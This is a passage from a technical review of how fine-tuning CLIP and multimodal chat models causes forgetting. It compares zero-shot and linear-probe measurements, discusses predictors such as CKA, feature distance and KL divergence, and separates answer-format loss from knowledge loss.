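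The two averages also cover different benchmarks. The zero-shot average includes cars, flowers and food, where CLIP lost more than 50 points each, and the probe average does not. Only DTD (textures) and EuroSAT (satellite images) appear in both, and zero-shot accuracy on these two fell by a combined 55 points. Probe accuracy fell by a mean of 2.92 points over five datasets, or 14.6 points in total. Unless it rose a great deal on the other three probe datasets, the choice of benchmarks cannot explain the gap between the zero-shot and probe losses.

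### Both measurements on the same models

The appendix to Mukhoti and colleagues' paper allows a cleaner comparison because it reports both measures for the same ViT-B/32 models. Models fine-tuned on each of nine datasets were tested on eight others, giving 72 pairs of datasets. After ordinary fine-tuning, zero-shot accuracy fell by 15.6 points on average and probe accuracy by 4.7. Zero-shot accuracy fell in 65 pairs, and in 63 of those it fell by more than probe accuracy did. In seven of the 65, probe accuracy did not fall.

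The averages hide very different cases:

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Zero-shot change | Linear-probe change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Stanford Cars | −46.1 | −5.7 |
| EuroSAT | RESISC45 | −28.4 | −2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | EuroSAT | −18.1 | −0.2 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | −46.2 | −24.1 |
| SVHN | DTD | −24.1 | −18.1 |
| EuroSAT | GTSRB | −6.4 | −8.4 |
| GTSRB | SVHN | +2.7 | +16.8 |

In the first three rows, a linear classifier could still recover most of what the model could no longer name. After training on the house numbers of SVHN, much of it could no longer be recovered this way. The last two rows show that zero-shot accuracy can also understate a change in the features. CLIP recognises few traffic signs by name before fine-tuning, so it has little zero-shot accuracy to lose on GTSRB. Training on traffic signs made the features much better for reading house numbers, but barely improved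 the model's accuracy at matching those numbers to text.

However, a one-point drop in probe accuracy is not equivalent to a one-point drop in zero-shot accuracy. After fine-tuning on MNIST, probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.9% to 79.3%. This 15.6-point drop is far smaller than the 58-point drop in zero-shot accuracy, but the probe made four times as many errors as before.

Zero-shot and probe accuracy can also diverge without any fine-tuning. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), which studied models during pretraining, reports that enlarging the text encoder can lower zero-shot accuracy but does not lower average probe accuracy over 31 datasets. Zero-shot accuracy depends on how well the image and text encoders are aligned, and that alignment can get worse even when the image features do not.

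Weight interpolation appears to repair the features as well as their alignment with the class names. Mukhoti and colleagues applied WiSE-FT, a weight interpolation method, to three of their models and chose the mixing coefficient based on accuracy on the target dataset. Interpolation reduced the mean drop in probe accuracy on five other datasets from 5.6 to 1.2 points for the EuroSAT model, but only from 11.0 to 7.2 points for the SVHN model.

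### Why a bias towards trained classes cannot explain these losses

Mai and colleagues traced most of the errors in their experiments to inflated logits for the trained classes. That explanation cannot work on a benchmark whose candidate labels are only its own classes. Let $s_c(x)$ be the logit of class $c$ for image $x$, $\mathcal{S}$ the trained classes and $\mathcal{B}$ the candidates. Suppose fine-tuning adds a bias $b(x)$ to every trained class. If $\mathcal{B}$ contains no trained class, then

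$$
\arg\max_{c\in\mathcal{B}}\big(s_c(x)+b(x)\,\mathbb{1}[c\in\mathcal{S}]\big)=\arg\max_{c\in\mathcal{B}}\,s_c(x)
$$

When the model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 classifies Stanford Cars images, it chooses among 196 car models and cannot answer "frog". A bias toward the CIFAR-10 class names therefore has no effect on its answers, however large the bias is or however much it varies between images. The 46-point loss must come from a change in how the model ranks the car models.

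The argument is weaker where the class lists overlap. RESISC45 and CIFAR-10 both have categories for airplanes and ships, so a model tuned on CIFAR-10 could favour those two answers for aerial photographs. ImageNet also shares many categories with Caltech101 and Oxford Pets, but accuracy on those two datasets fell least.

A different kind of bias can still arise among the absent classes. Suppose that after fine-tuning, a typical airplane photograph has a similarity of 0.19 with "airplane" and 0.20 with "ship", while a typical ship photograph has 0.15 and 0.22. The model classifies both as "ship". Adding the same constant to both scores, as Mai and colleagues' correction does for all absent classes, doesn't change either prediction. Subtracting 0.04 from "ship" alone corrects the airplane and leaves the ship right, because "ship" leads by only 0.01 on the airplane but by 0.07 on the ship.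 The encoder still separates the two photographs, and a linear probe could learn the correction from labelled examples. If "ship" led by the same amount on both, no correction to these two scores would help.

### How much a probe can relearn

Knowledge could be lost even when probe accuracy stays high, because a probe measures what can be learned from the features, which may be much more than the model still knows. The CIFAR-10 probe, for example, trains on 5,000 labelled images per category. On easy benchmarks, even poor features are enough for a high score. A linear classifier trained on raw MNIST pixels, with no encoder, gets about 92% of the digits right. An unchanged probe score on MNIST is therefore weak evidence about what fine-tuning did.

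A probe can also amplify differences that have almost disappeared, so it can recover knowledge that fine-tuning has weakened but not erased. Suppose fine-tuning shrinks the difference between maples and oaks along one direction in feature space to a tenth of its former size. Zero-shot classification compares image and text embeddings along all directions at once, so the small remaining difference hardly affects the answer. A probe can give that direction ten times the weight and recover the distinction, provided that other variation along it has shrunk too.

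If relearning hides damage, probe accuracy should fall less relative to zero-shot accuracy on benchmarks where the probe has more labels. Mukhoti and colleagues' results allow a rough check. The table shows the average change on each benchmark across the eight models fine-tuned on other datasets. It leaves out digits and traffic signs, because training on one of those datasets often improves accuracy on another.

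| Benchmark | Probe's training images per category | Zero-shot change | Probe change | Probe loss as share of zero-shot loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD | 40 | −12.7 | −7.1 | 56% |
| Stanford Cars | 42 | −23.2 | −8.7 | 38% |
| RESISC45 | 420 | −24.6 | −4.8 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | −27.4 | −11.7 | 43% |
| EuroSAT | 1,960 | −16.6 | −1.8 | 11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | −25.3 | −7.3 | 29% |

The shares tend to fall as the number of labels rises, which gives the objection some support. But the trend is far from consistent, and the benchmarks differ in subject and difficulty. Even with 40 images per category, the probe on DTD lost only about half as much as zero-shot classification did.

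### Tests that leave less room for relearning

Training probes with few labels would help to distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge that is only disconnected from class names, because a probe trained on one to four images per category has to rely on structure that is already prominent in the features. One could plot probe accuracy against the number of labels for the original and the fine-tuned encoder. If the curves match at every number of labels although zero-shot accuracy has collapsed, the encoder still separates the categories but its features no longer match the class names. A gap that starts wide and closes with thousands of labels would mean that the distinctions between categories have become weaker, and a gap that never closes would mean that a linear classifier can no longer find them.

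Classifying images by their distance to each class's mean features is a stricter test, because it cannot give extra weight to a direction in feature space along which the classes differ only slightly. It still needs labelled images to compute the means. Mai and colleagues used this test within a dataset, and it could be repeated on unrelated benchmarks.

Repairing the text side would test the disconnection view most directly. One way is to fit a single matrix $M$ that maps the fine-tuned embeddings back to the original ones, using unlabelled images $x_j$ that show none of the benchmark's categories:

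$$
\min_M\sum_j\big\lVert M f_\theta(x_j)-f_{\theta_0}(x_j)\big\rVert^2
$$

The model then compares $Mf_\theta(x)$ with the original text embeddings. Because $(Mf_\theta(x))\cdot g(t)=f_\theta(x)\cdot(M^\top g(t))$, this is equivalent to multiplying every text embedding by $M^\top$ to suit the new features. For ViT-B/32, $M$ has 512 × 512 entries, so fitting it requires many varied images. None of these images show maples or oaks, so the fit cannot relearn the difference between the two. If zero-shot accuracy on trees recovers, the encoder must have kept that difference.

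FLYP, the caption-style method of Goyal and colleagues, trains the text encoder alongside the image encoder. In Mukhoti and colleagues' nine-target comparison, its mean zero-shot loss was 21.8 points, compared with 15.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. This is not the same test, because FLYP trains the text encoder only on the names of the target categories. The text encoder is not trained to match where the image encoder now places images of other categories.

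### How both views can be right

Mukhoti and colleagues found that fine-tuning damaged CLIP's features, while Mai and colleagues found that it improved them in the same version of the model. Much of the disagreement comes from which untrained categories they tested. The two studies share four target datasets. The table shows how fine-tuning changed the features' ability to distinguish untrained categories at increasing distance from the target dataset. The second column gives Mai and colleagues' change in class-mean accuracy after training on about half of the dataset's classes. The other columns give Mukhoti and colleagues' probe changes after training on all of them.

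| Target | Other half of the same dataset | A similar dataset | Dataset with the largest probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | +9.6 | −2.2 (RESISC45) | −9.8 (CIFAR-100) |
| CIFAR-100 | +7.6 | +1.5 (CIFAR-10) | −5.1 (DTD) |
| RESISC45 | −0.3 | +0.7 (EuroSAT) | −8.9 (CIFAR-100) |
| DTD | +0.5 | – | −8.2 (CIFAR-100) |

Fine-tuning on satellite images can improve the features for other satellite images and worsen them for animals and household objects. The last two columns describe the same models, so distance from the fine-tuning data matters even when the training is the same. Distance cannot explain everything, because Mai and colleagues also trained more gently.

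They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 0.00001 for CLIP, and Mukhoti and colleagues used AdamW with the same rate. On EuroSAT, the SGD run made about 2,600 updates and the AdamW run about 1,800, but the SGD updates were probably much smaller because AdamW rescales the gradients. The SGD run still learned the target task, with accuracy on the five trained land types rising from 43.1% to 98.9%.

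The outcome depends on more than the choice of optimiser. Hwang and colleagues' harsh recipe also used SGD, and Adam preserved the benefit in Mai and colleagues' experiments when its learning rate and weight decay were low enough.

Training time seems to matter less for this disagreement. In Mai and colleagues' experiments, accuracy among the absent classes rose in the first few epochs and then stayed level. In Mukhoti and colleagues' EuroSAT models, probe accuracy on the other datasets was below its starting point for almost all of fine-tuning. Longer or harsher training could still destroy features that were at first only disconnected from class names, but the severe zero-shot losses that Zhai and colleagues and Xia report are not enough to tell whether this happened.

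The studies also use class names differently. Mai and colleagues' classifier kept a column for every absent class, initially copied from its text embedding, and training changed these columns along with the encoder. Mukhoti and colleagues' zero-shot test uses names that played no part in training. This difference may explain why names remained so much more useful within a dataset. On the untrained half of RESISC45, accuracy among the absent classes rose from 58.8% to 66.2% although class-mean accuracy did not improve, so the images fit their classifier weights better without becoming easier to tell apart. On iWildCam's camera-trap images, class-mean accuracy barely changed, but the images fit the classifier less well.

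### An experiment that would settle the matter

A decisive experiment would vary distance and training separately. It would fine-tune one CLIP model on half the classes of EuroSAT and another on half the classes of CIFAR-100, using both SGD and AdamW. For each optimiser, it would try several learning rates and training lengths, then compare models with matching accuracy on the trained classes. It would test every model on the untrained classes of its own dataset, a similar dataset and several unrelated ones, with only the test classes as candidates.

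On each test, the researchers would record zero-shot accuracy before and after fitting $M$, class-mean accuracy, and probe accuracy with 1, 4, 16 and all available labels per category. They would also run the class-mean and probe tests on an encoder with random weights to show how much a classifier can learn without pretrained knowledge.

If $M$ restored most of the zero-shot accuracy on unrelated datasets, the disconnection view would be right for those datasets. If it did not, but class means and small probes still worked as well as before, the images of different categories would have moved in different ways, and each name would need its own correction. If all the measures fell, including the probe with every label, fine-tuning would have removed distinctions the original features contained. The existing results suggest that the answer will depend on the fine-tuning dataset, and that training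 on CIFAR-10 mostly breaks connections while training on SVHN substantially damages the features themselves.

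## Which changes inside the model predict the loss

People who fine-tune CLIP for a specialised field often have no labelled benchmark to test what the model has lost. They could instead look for warning signs inside the model, but the right measurement depends on what causes the loss. If large updates cause it, the distance between the old and new weights should predict it. If damaged features cause it, the change in the features should predict it better. If biased outputs cause it, the bias should be measurable in the model's answers.

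### Distance between weights and between features

The L2SP penalty limits the squared distance between the encoder's current and pretrained weights, $\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert_2^2$, which can be computed without images. LDIFS penalises the feature distance, which is computed from a set of images by averaging the squared distance between each image's old and new features, including those from the inner layers.

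Mukhoti and colleagues tracked both distances while fine-tuning CLIP with six methods. Models trained with the four methods that have no penalty moved steadily away from the original model by both measures and forgot the most. With L2SP, the features drifted at first, then moved partway back. Mukhoti and colleagues call the correlation between feature distance and forgetting strong, but show it in plots and give no coefficient.

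After training on EuroSAT, the LDIFS model was farther from the original than the L2SP model in its weights but closer in its features. It also forgot less. When both methods started from a linear probe, mean linear-probe accuracy on other datasets rose by 1.32 points with LDIFS and fell by 0.85 with L2SP. LDIFS had the better result on eight of ten targets, so feature distance predicts forgetting better than weight distance for this pair.

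### Distance between feature distributions

Huang and colleagues found a case where feature distance fails to predict the loss. On EuroSAT, their methods FDA and Proxy-FDA moved the features farther than LDIFS did, yet mean probe accuracy on other datasets rose by more (1.61 and 1.74 points). Feature distance measures how far each image has moved from its own old position, so it increases when two photographs of similar forests swap places, even though the overall arrangement is the same.

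Optimal-transport dataset distance (OTDD) compares the two sets of features as wholes. It treats the old features as a pile of sand and finds the cheapest way to move the sand into the shape of the new ones. Let $\pi_{ij}$ be the amount moved from old feature $\hat z_i$ to new feature $z_j$. Apart from a final root, the distance is

$$
\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\Big(\lVert\hat z_i-z_j\rVert^{p}+W(\hat c_i,c_j)^{p}\Big)
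$$

where $p$ is a fixed power, $\hat c_i$ and $c_j$ are the clusters that the two features belong to, and $W$ is the transport distance between those clusters. Moving a feature therefore costs more if it ends up in a cluster with a different position or shape. Huang and colleagues obtain the clusters by dividing each class into smaller groups, separately for the old and the new features.

By this measure, FDA and Proxy-FDA stayed closer to the original model than LDIFS did, and they also forgot less. This is weak evidence because it comes from one target and the methods' probe accuracies differ by less than half a point. FDA also trains the model to preserve neighbourhoods, so a measure sensitive to clusters is likely to favour it.

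### Similarity of pairwise relations

Another group of measures ignores the positions of the features and asks whether the same images are still similar to each other. Suzuki and colleagues use representational similarity analysis (RSA). For the original and the fine-tuned model, they compute the cosine distance between every pair of embeddings from Flickr8K, a set of captioned photographs:

$$
D_{ij}=1-\cos(z_i,z_j)
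$$

The score is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of distances, and a score of 1 means the relations are unchanged. The table shows these scores alongside average zero-shot accuracy on ten benchmarks after training on ImageNet.

| Method | RSA score | Zero-shot average |
|---|---|---|
| FLYP | 0.825 | 49.5% |
| SnD | 0.847 | 54.4% |
| FLYP with CC3M pairs | 0.850 | 58.1% |
| DiVE, cosine variant | 0.949 | 61.7% |
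| DiVE, pairwise loss only | 0.976 | 62.7% |
| DiVE, average loss only | 0.978 | 62.9% |
| DiVE | 0.981 | 63.7% |

The score and accuracy columns rank the seven models in the same order, but equal rises in score don't bring equal rises in accuracy. From SnD to FLYP with CC3M pairs, accuracy rises by 3.7 points and the score by only 0.003. From there to the next model, accuracy rises by 3.6 points and the score by 0.099. Four of the seven models are also versions of one method, which explicitly limits how the embeddings move.

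Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a close relative. Subtract the mean from each model's features, then let $K^0_{ij}$ and $K_{ij}$ be the inner products of images $i$ and $j$ before and after fine-tuning. Linear CKA is

$$
\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K^0_{ij}K_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(K^0_{ij})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}}
$$

This is the cosine similarity between two tables of pairwise similarities, so 1 again means no change. Xia computes it in each of the encoder's 12 blocks, using the vector that represents the whole image, and averages the results. This requires about 200 unlabelled images from the target dataset.

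Xia compared CKA with several other signals. Embedding drift is $1-\cos(z_0,z)$, where $z_0$ and $z$ are an image's output embeddings before and after fine-tuning. Relative weight change is $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2/\lVert W_0\rVert_2$. The table gives each signal's rank correlation with CIFAR-100 retention, first over the 48 runs on EuroSAT and Pets, then over 48 runs on DTD and GTSRB that Xia added after fixing the analysis. A signal is useful if its correlation is close to 1 or −1.

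| Signal | EuroSAT and Pets | DTD and GTSRB | DTD and GTSRB, after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Embedding drift | −0.92 | −0.94 | −0.95 |
| Relative weight change | −0.84 | −0.88 | −0.94 |
| Attention entropy, size of change | −0.84 | −0.73 | −0.94 |
| Attention entropy, signed change | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

On EuroSAT and Pets, CKA measured after the first of six epochs predicted final retention about as well (0.959) as CKA measured at the end (0.960), because the order of the runs hardly changed in between. The learning rate was near its peak in the first epoch, when the median run made 40% of its total weight change. Xia warns that CKA measured after the first epoch may predict retention less well if the learning rate rises more slowly.

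CKA's lead over the other signals is uncertain. The 48 runs come from only 16 combinations of target, method and learning rate, and resampling these combinations showed no clear difference between CKA and either embedding drift or weight change. After one epoch on DTD and GTSRB, four of the five signals predicted the loss about equally well.

The same CKA value can also correspond to different amounts of loss on different targets. The best fully tuned models retained 7.0% of their CIFAR-100 accuracy after tuning on traffic signs and 21.8% after pets, even though CKA was higher for traffic signs (0.711 versus 0.676), which suggests less damage.

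Like the FDA penalty, CKA does not change when all the features rotate together, even though such a rotation would separate the images from their text embeddings. Its success suggests that forgetting in these runs went along with changes in how images relate to one another, and that a shared rotation was not the main problem.

### Attention entropy

Xia began with a different hypothesis, that forgetting shows up in where the encoder looks. In each block, the vector for the whole image draws information from the image patches in proportions $a_1,\ldots,a_n$ that add up to 1. The entropy of these proportions is

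$$
H=-\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j\log a_j
$$

Entropy is 0 if all the attention falls on one patch. It is highest when attention is spread evenly, which gives about 3.9 for the 49 patches of ViT-B/32. Xia expected aggressive fine-tuning to concentrate attention and lower the entropy.

The signed change in entropy predicted the loss poorly across settings, with a correlation of only 0.361. On EuroSAT, the best full-tuning run raised entropy by 0.99% and retained 41.2% of CIFAR-100 accuracy, while the best LoRA run raised entropy by 0.98% and retained 86.4%.

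Whether attention in the later blocks spreads out or narrows seems to depend on the target dataset. It spread out in seven of eight EuroSAT configurations and in none of the eight for Pets. Xia's explanation is that land use shows in texture across the whole image, while a breed shows in one animal. This implied that attention should also spread out on the textures of DTD and narrow on the traffic signs of GTSRB. It spread out in seven of eight DTD configurations and in none of the eight for GTSRB.

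Within one combination of target and method, entropy follows forgetting closely, with an average absolute correlation of 0.860. But a user would have to know beforehand whether a rise or a fall in entropy indicates forgetting. With the direction fixed in advance, the average correlation drops to 0.385, compared with 0.787 for CKA.

### Change in the outputs on the new task

A newer proposal looks only at the model's answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, predict forgetting from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new outputs, averaged over inputs $x$ from the new task:

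$$
\mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_y p_0(y\mid x)\log\frac{p_0(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}
$$

Here $p_0$ and $p$ are the probabilities that the original and the fine-tuned model assign to answer $y$. The divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities, and large if the fine-tuned model assigns low probability to answers that were likely under the original model.

In one study, researchers took a three-layer network that had learned to classify handwritten digits and clothing, trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how much it had forgotten about clothing. Any even answer counted as correct for an even digit, so many output distributions could reach full accuracy. A quadratic function of the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of weight change and 52% to 55% for changes in the network's internal activations.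 In language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) gives a reason to expect a link between forgetting and how much the model's predictions change. If the old model's probabilities match the true ones on the old task, the increase in cross-entropy loss on that task after fine-tuning equals the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. But this holds for inputs from the old task, which a CLIP user cannot list. The claim that the divergence on *new* inputs also predicts forgetting is empirical.

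Later results with language models are mixed. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the relationship does not always hold in its experiments. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation after training on one dataset and often a negative one after training on another, though each correlation is based on only six models.

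Shenfeld and colleagues' digit experiment is image classification, but on a very small scale and without class names in text. They did not test CLIP, and the two later checks used language models. The result also may not apply directly to CLIP because most image datasets allow only one correct label per picture, which leaves less room for equally accurate models to differ in their outputs. Suppose CLIP gives a dog photograph 80% for "dog" and 20% for "cat", and two fine-tuned models both give 99% and 1%. The divergence is 0.43 for both, even if only one of them can still recognize airplanes.

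A longer list of candidate texts would make the measure more sensitive. Ding and colleagues' VR-LwF in effect already does this with 100 nonsense sentences. Its penalty on the sentences' probabilities equals the KL divergence on target images plus a constant, and it removed nearly all the zero-shot loss when both encoders were trainable. This supports the general idea for CLIP, but the experiment wasn't designed to compare KL divergence with other predictors.

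Measurements of outputs and features may also differ because the two change at different speeds. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports that training on a narrower range of data changes a language model's outputs quickly, while its internal representations drift slowly as noise from the updates accumulates. Until that drift becomes large, the model behaves as if it had forgotten, although most of the representations are intact.

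### From correlation to cause

Raising the learning rate moves the weights farther, changes the features more and increases forgetting. Weight movement and feature change can therefore both correlate strongly with forgetting even if only one of them, or neither, causes it. To find a cause, researchers have to vary one while keeping the other as steady as they can.

Some experiments give partial evidence about the cause of the loss. Xia's last-block run changed the weights a great deal but caused relatively little forgetting, which is evidence against the total size of the weight change as the cause. In Xia's earlier study, higher attention entropy correlated with higher CIFAR-100 accuracy (0.61 on EuroSAT and 0.90 on Pets). Xia then added regularisers that raise entropy, but none had an effect that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of regularisers tried, so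 there is no good evidence that broader attention protects the model.

For CLIP, LDIFS comes closest to an intervention, because it changes ordinary fine-tuning only by adding a penalty on feature distance. This penalty removed the average loss of zero-shot ability. The comparison with L2SP makes it unlikely that LDIFS works only by keeping the weights close to their pretrained values. This is good evidence that limiting changes to the features prevents forgetting, but distance itself may not be the cause, since Proxy-FDA reduced forgetting even more while letting the features move farther.

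Shenfeld and colleagues ran a cleaner test in their small network. They worked out which labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL divergence, then trained the network on those labels. It forgot less than with any other training they tried. Changing the labels presumably changed the features too, so even this test does not completely isolate the effect of the outputs.

### Checks without labelled benchmarks

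A practitioner can set aside a few hundred unlabelled target images, try several training settings for one epoch, and compute CKA or embedding drift for each. Among settings that do about equally well on the target, the one that changed the features least is the safer choice. Xia tried this rule on the EuroSAT runs within two points of the best validation accuracy. A run chosen at random from these would retain 41.2% of CIFAR-100 accuracy on average. The run selected by CKA retained 50.1%, the one selected by embedding drift 56.9%, and the one selected by the size of the entropy change only 24.0%.

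Weight change is easier to compute but riskier to use for choosing a run. On DTD, choosing by weight change led to a run that retained 23.0%, when another with similar target accuracy retained 86.2%. If all the candidates show large changes, Xia suggests lowering the learning rate, switching to LoRA or interpolating the weights.

These checks rank settings but do not measure how much accuracy remains. Unlabelled images from outside the target dataset can help measure this. Mukhoti and colleagues used CIFAR and traffic-sign images in this way to measure feature distance, which requires no labels. One can also give the pretrained and fine-tuned models the same list of category names and count how often their answers differ. The difference in accuracy on those images cannot exceed the share of answers that changed. If the two models agree on 95% of a varied collection, fine-tuning has lowered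 accuracy on it by at most five percentage points. Frequent disagreement is harder to interpret because some of the changed answers may be corrections.

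## Whether multimodal chat models forget in the same way

CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a list of names. A multimodal chat model, such as LLaVA or Qwen2.5-VL, writes the name as text. Its vision encoder $g$, which in LLaVA comes from CLIP, turns the picture $x$ into feature vectors. An adapter $W$ maps these into the space where the language model represents words. The language model reads the result together with a question $q$ and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of an answer $y$ is

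$$
p(y\mid x,q)=\prod_t p\big(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,W g(x),\,q\big)
$$

Fine-tuning can change the image encoder, the adapter or the language model. Developers often freeze the encoder, so its features stay the same and a linear probe on them would score the same as before. Classification can still get worse, because the adapter may map unfamiliar images to the wrong place in the language model's input space. The language model may also become more likely to answer with words from its fine-tuning data, or give answers that don't fit the question.

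A chat model can also answer with a category from its tuning data, such as "frog", even when the prompt lists only car models. CLIP cannot make this mistake on its held-out benchmarks.

### Losses before any further tuning

Early chat models classified images much worse than their own encoders. In 2023, Zhai and colleagues measured 56.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, compared with 95.4% for the CLIP encoder inside it. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024), Zhang, Unell and colleagues investigated this problem in a later version, LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model reached at most 47.6% accuracy on ImageNet, even when they scored every class name and took the most probable one. A linear probe on the language model's last layer reached 77.1%, so most of the information needed for classification was still in that layer but was not reflected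 in the model's answers. After they trained only the adapter on ImageNet, the model wrote the right name for 85.7% of images.

The measured gap depends on how the test turns an answer into a category. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) distinguishes tests that match a free description to a class, tests that offer a few options, and tests that use a fixed list of classes, as an ordinary classifier does. It reports that studies using different methods have reached conflicting conclusions. Zhang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B trailed CLIP on ImageNet by 46 points with 100 candidate names but by 6 points with two.

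### Tuning LLaVA on one dataset

Zhai and colleagues tested chat models as well as CLIP, whose accuracy on other datasets fell to chance after training on MNIST. They fine-tuned LLaVA 7B and 13B for three epochs on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or miniImageNet, with each label written as a sentence such as "The object is a(n) airplane." In one version they trained only the adapter, and in the other they also trained LoRA corrections to the language model. The vision encoder stayed frozen in both. To measure accuracy, they prompted the chat models to choose one label from a list of the dataset's labels and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether the answer matched the correct one.

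They later rescored the answers with CLIP's text encoder instead of GPT-3.5, finding the label closest to each answer. The table gives both scores for the 7B model with only the adapter trained.

| Tuned on | Tested on | Scoring | Before | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | GPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 64.5% | 52.3% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Closest label | 68.1% | 71.1% | 58.4% | 45.3% |
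| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GPT-3.5 | 34.5% | 47.3% | 40.8% | 36.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Closest label | 44.9% | 45.4% | 39.5% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | miniImageNet | GPT-3.5 | 14.1% | 34.9% | 32.4% | 30.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | miniImageNet | Closest label | 28.4% | 27.1% | 26.2% | 24.8% |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 9.2% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Closest label | 68.1% | 80.6% | 81.1% | 80.9% |

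When GPT-3.5 judged the answers, fine-tuning for one epoch on any of the three photograph datasets raised accuracy on the other two in five of six cases. In all six, accuracy then fell over the next two epochs. Zhai and colleagues attribute the early rise to better alignment between image features and text, but much of it may have a simpler cause. Closest-label scores barely rose, so the model had probably learned mainly to give short answers that GPT-3.5 could accept. The later fall appears under both scoring methods.

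Training the language model along with the adapter reduced accuracy far more than training the adapter alone. After one epoch on CIFAR-100 with LoRA, the 7B model scored 3.3% on CIFAR-10. When only the adapter was trained, three epochs on CIFAR-100 lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 25.2 points for the 7B model and only slightly less, 24.6 points, for the 13B model.

### Answers taken from the tuning set

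The wrong answers show that the models had kept some ability to recognise the images. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned the language model on CIFAR-10 with LoRA, then tested the model on miniImageNet. It labelled 95% of French bulldogs "dog", 75% of aircraft carriers "ship" and the rest of the carriers "airplane". These are the closest CIFAR-10 labels, so the model still recognised the general kind of object but had stopped using the more specific names.

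This resembles Mai and colleagues' account of CLIP, in which the trained classes score higher than the right answer. It is unknown whether the model still scored "French bulldog" above other miniImageNet names for the bulldog images. Scoring only those names, as Zhang and colleagues did with models they had not tuned, would help answer this.

Such answers are hard to grade. Over three epochs, this model's accuracy on miniImageNet rose from 14.1% to 17.9% when GPT-3.5 graded the answers, but fell from 28.4% to 6.8% when each answer was matched to the closest label. GPT-3.5 may have accepted "dog" for some breeds, and Zhai and colleagues found it hard to decide whether "dog" should count for an African hunting dog.

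The MNIST rows in the table reflect answers in the wrong format. One model tuned on digits answered "The airplane is 8" when shown an airplane. GPT-3.5 marked this wrong, while the closest-label method counted it as "airplane". By closest label, the model did better on CIFAR-10 than before tuning, so the drop from 56.7% to 9.3% under GPT-3.5's marking does not mean that it had lost the ability to recognise the dataset's objects.

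### Separating format from knowledge

Chen, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *SEFE*, call it superficial forgetting when a model answers in the wrong format, and essential forgetting when the format is right but the answer is wrong. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on eight tasks in sequence, the third being ImageNet classification. Answers in the first task, ScienceQA, are option letters, while answers in the last are words. After full fine-tuning on all eight, the model scored 2.95% on ScienceQA. When they rewrote a fifth of each task's training questions to use other answer styles, such as yes/no or a short explanation, it scored 74.5%, so nearly all of the apparent loss had been due to format.

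ImageNet was different. With LoRA, final accuracy was 41.3%, and varied answer styles left it at 39.3%. It reached 83.1% only when Chen and colleagues also protected important weights. After each task $i$, they marked the largest 2% of entries in the LoRA update with a mask $R_i$. While training on a later task $j$, they penalised changes in the marked places:

$$
\lambda\sum_{i<j}\big\lVert R_i\odot\Delta W_j\big\rVert_1
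$$

A chat model can hold information that it fails to express. Before tuning, LLaVA-1.5's probe accuracy was about 30 points above the accuracy of its best answers, so treating a well-formatted wrong answer as a true loss of knowledge goes too far. A probe after the eight tasks would be needed to tell whether the model had lost the ImageNet distinctions.

Format and recognition may not be fully separable either. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple linear classifier that learns both which class is right and how to phrase the answer. Fitting the phrasing can shift the boundary between classes, even if every training label is correct.

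Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, directly measured a bias towards the kind of answers used in fine-tuning. They trained LLaVA-OneVision to count objects, then asked it to caption ordinary pictures and recorded the probability of number words. One tuned model wrote "There are 2 photos in the photo". Across training steps and methods, a higher probability of number words was associated with lower accuracy on eight held-out benchmarks (rank correlation −0.84). Much of the lost accuracy returned when they next trained the model on medical questions. Since such questions are not well represented in those benchmarks, the counting training probably had not erased the knowledge needed for them.

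Tuning the whole language model to classify 200 bird species raised accuracy on that task by 40 points and left the held-out average unchanged, whereas tuning it to count lowered that average by 7.7 points. This may be because the model answered the bird questions with an option letter, a format that some of the held-out benchmarks share. Those benchmarks cover diagrams, documents and science questions, so this result does not show that the model could still name cars or flowers.

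### New images and new questions

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, tested images and questions separately. They turned ImageNet into questions with four options, using CLIP to find wrong options that resembled the picture, and tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B for one epoch. They then tested four combinations:

| | Familiar images | New images |
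|---|---|---|
| Familiar question (which class is this?) | ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 | Flowers102, Caltech101, Stanford Cars |
| New questions | ImageWikiQA, about facts such as a species' habitat | MMMU and VMCBench, two general tests |

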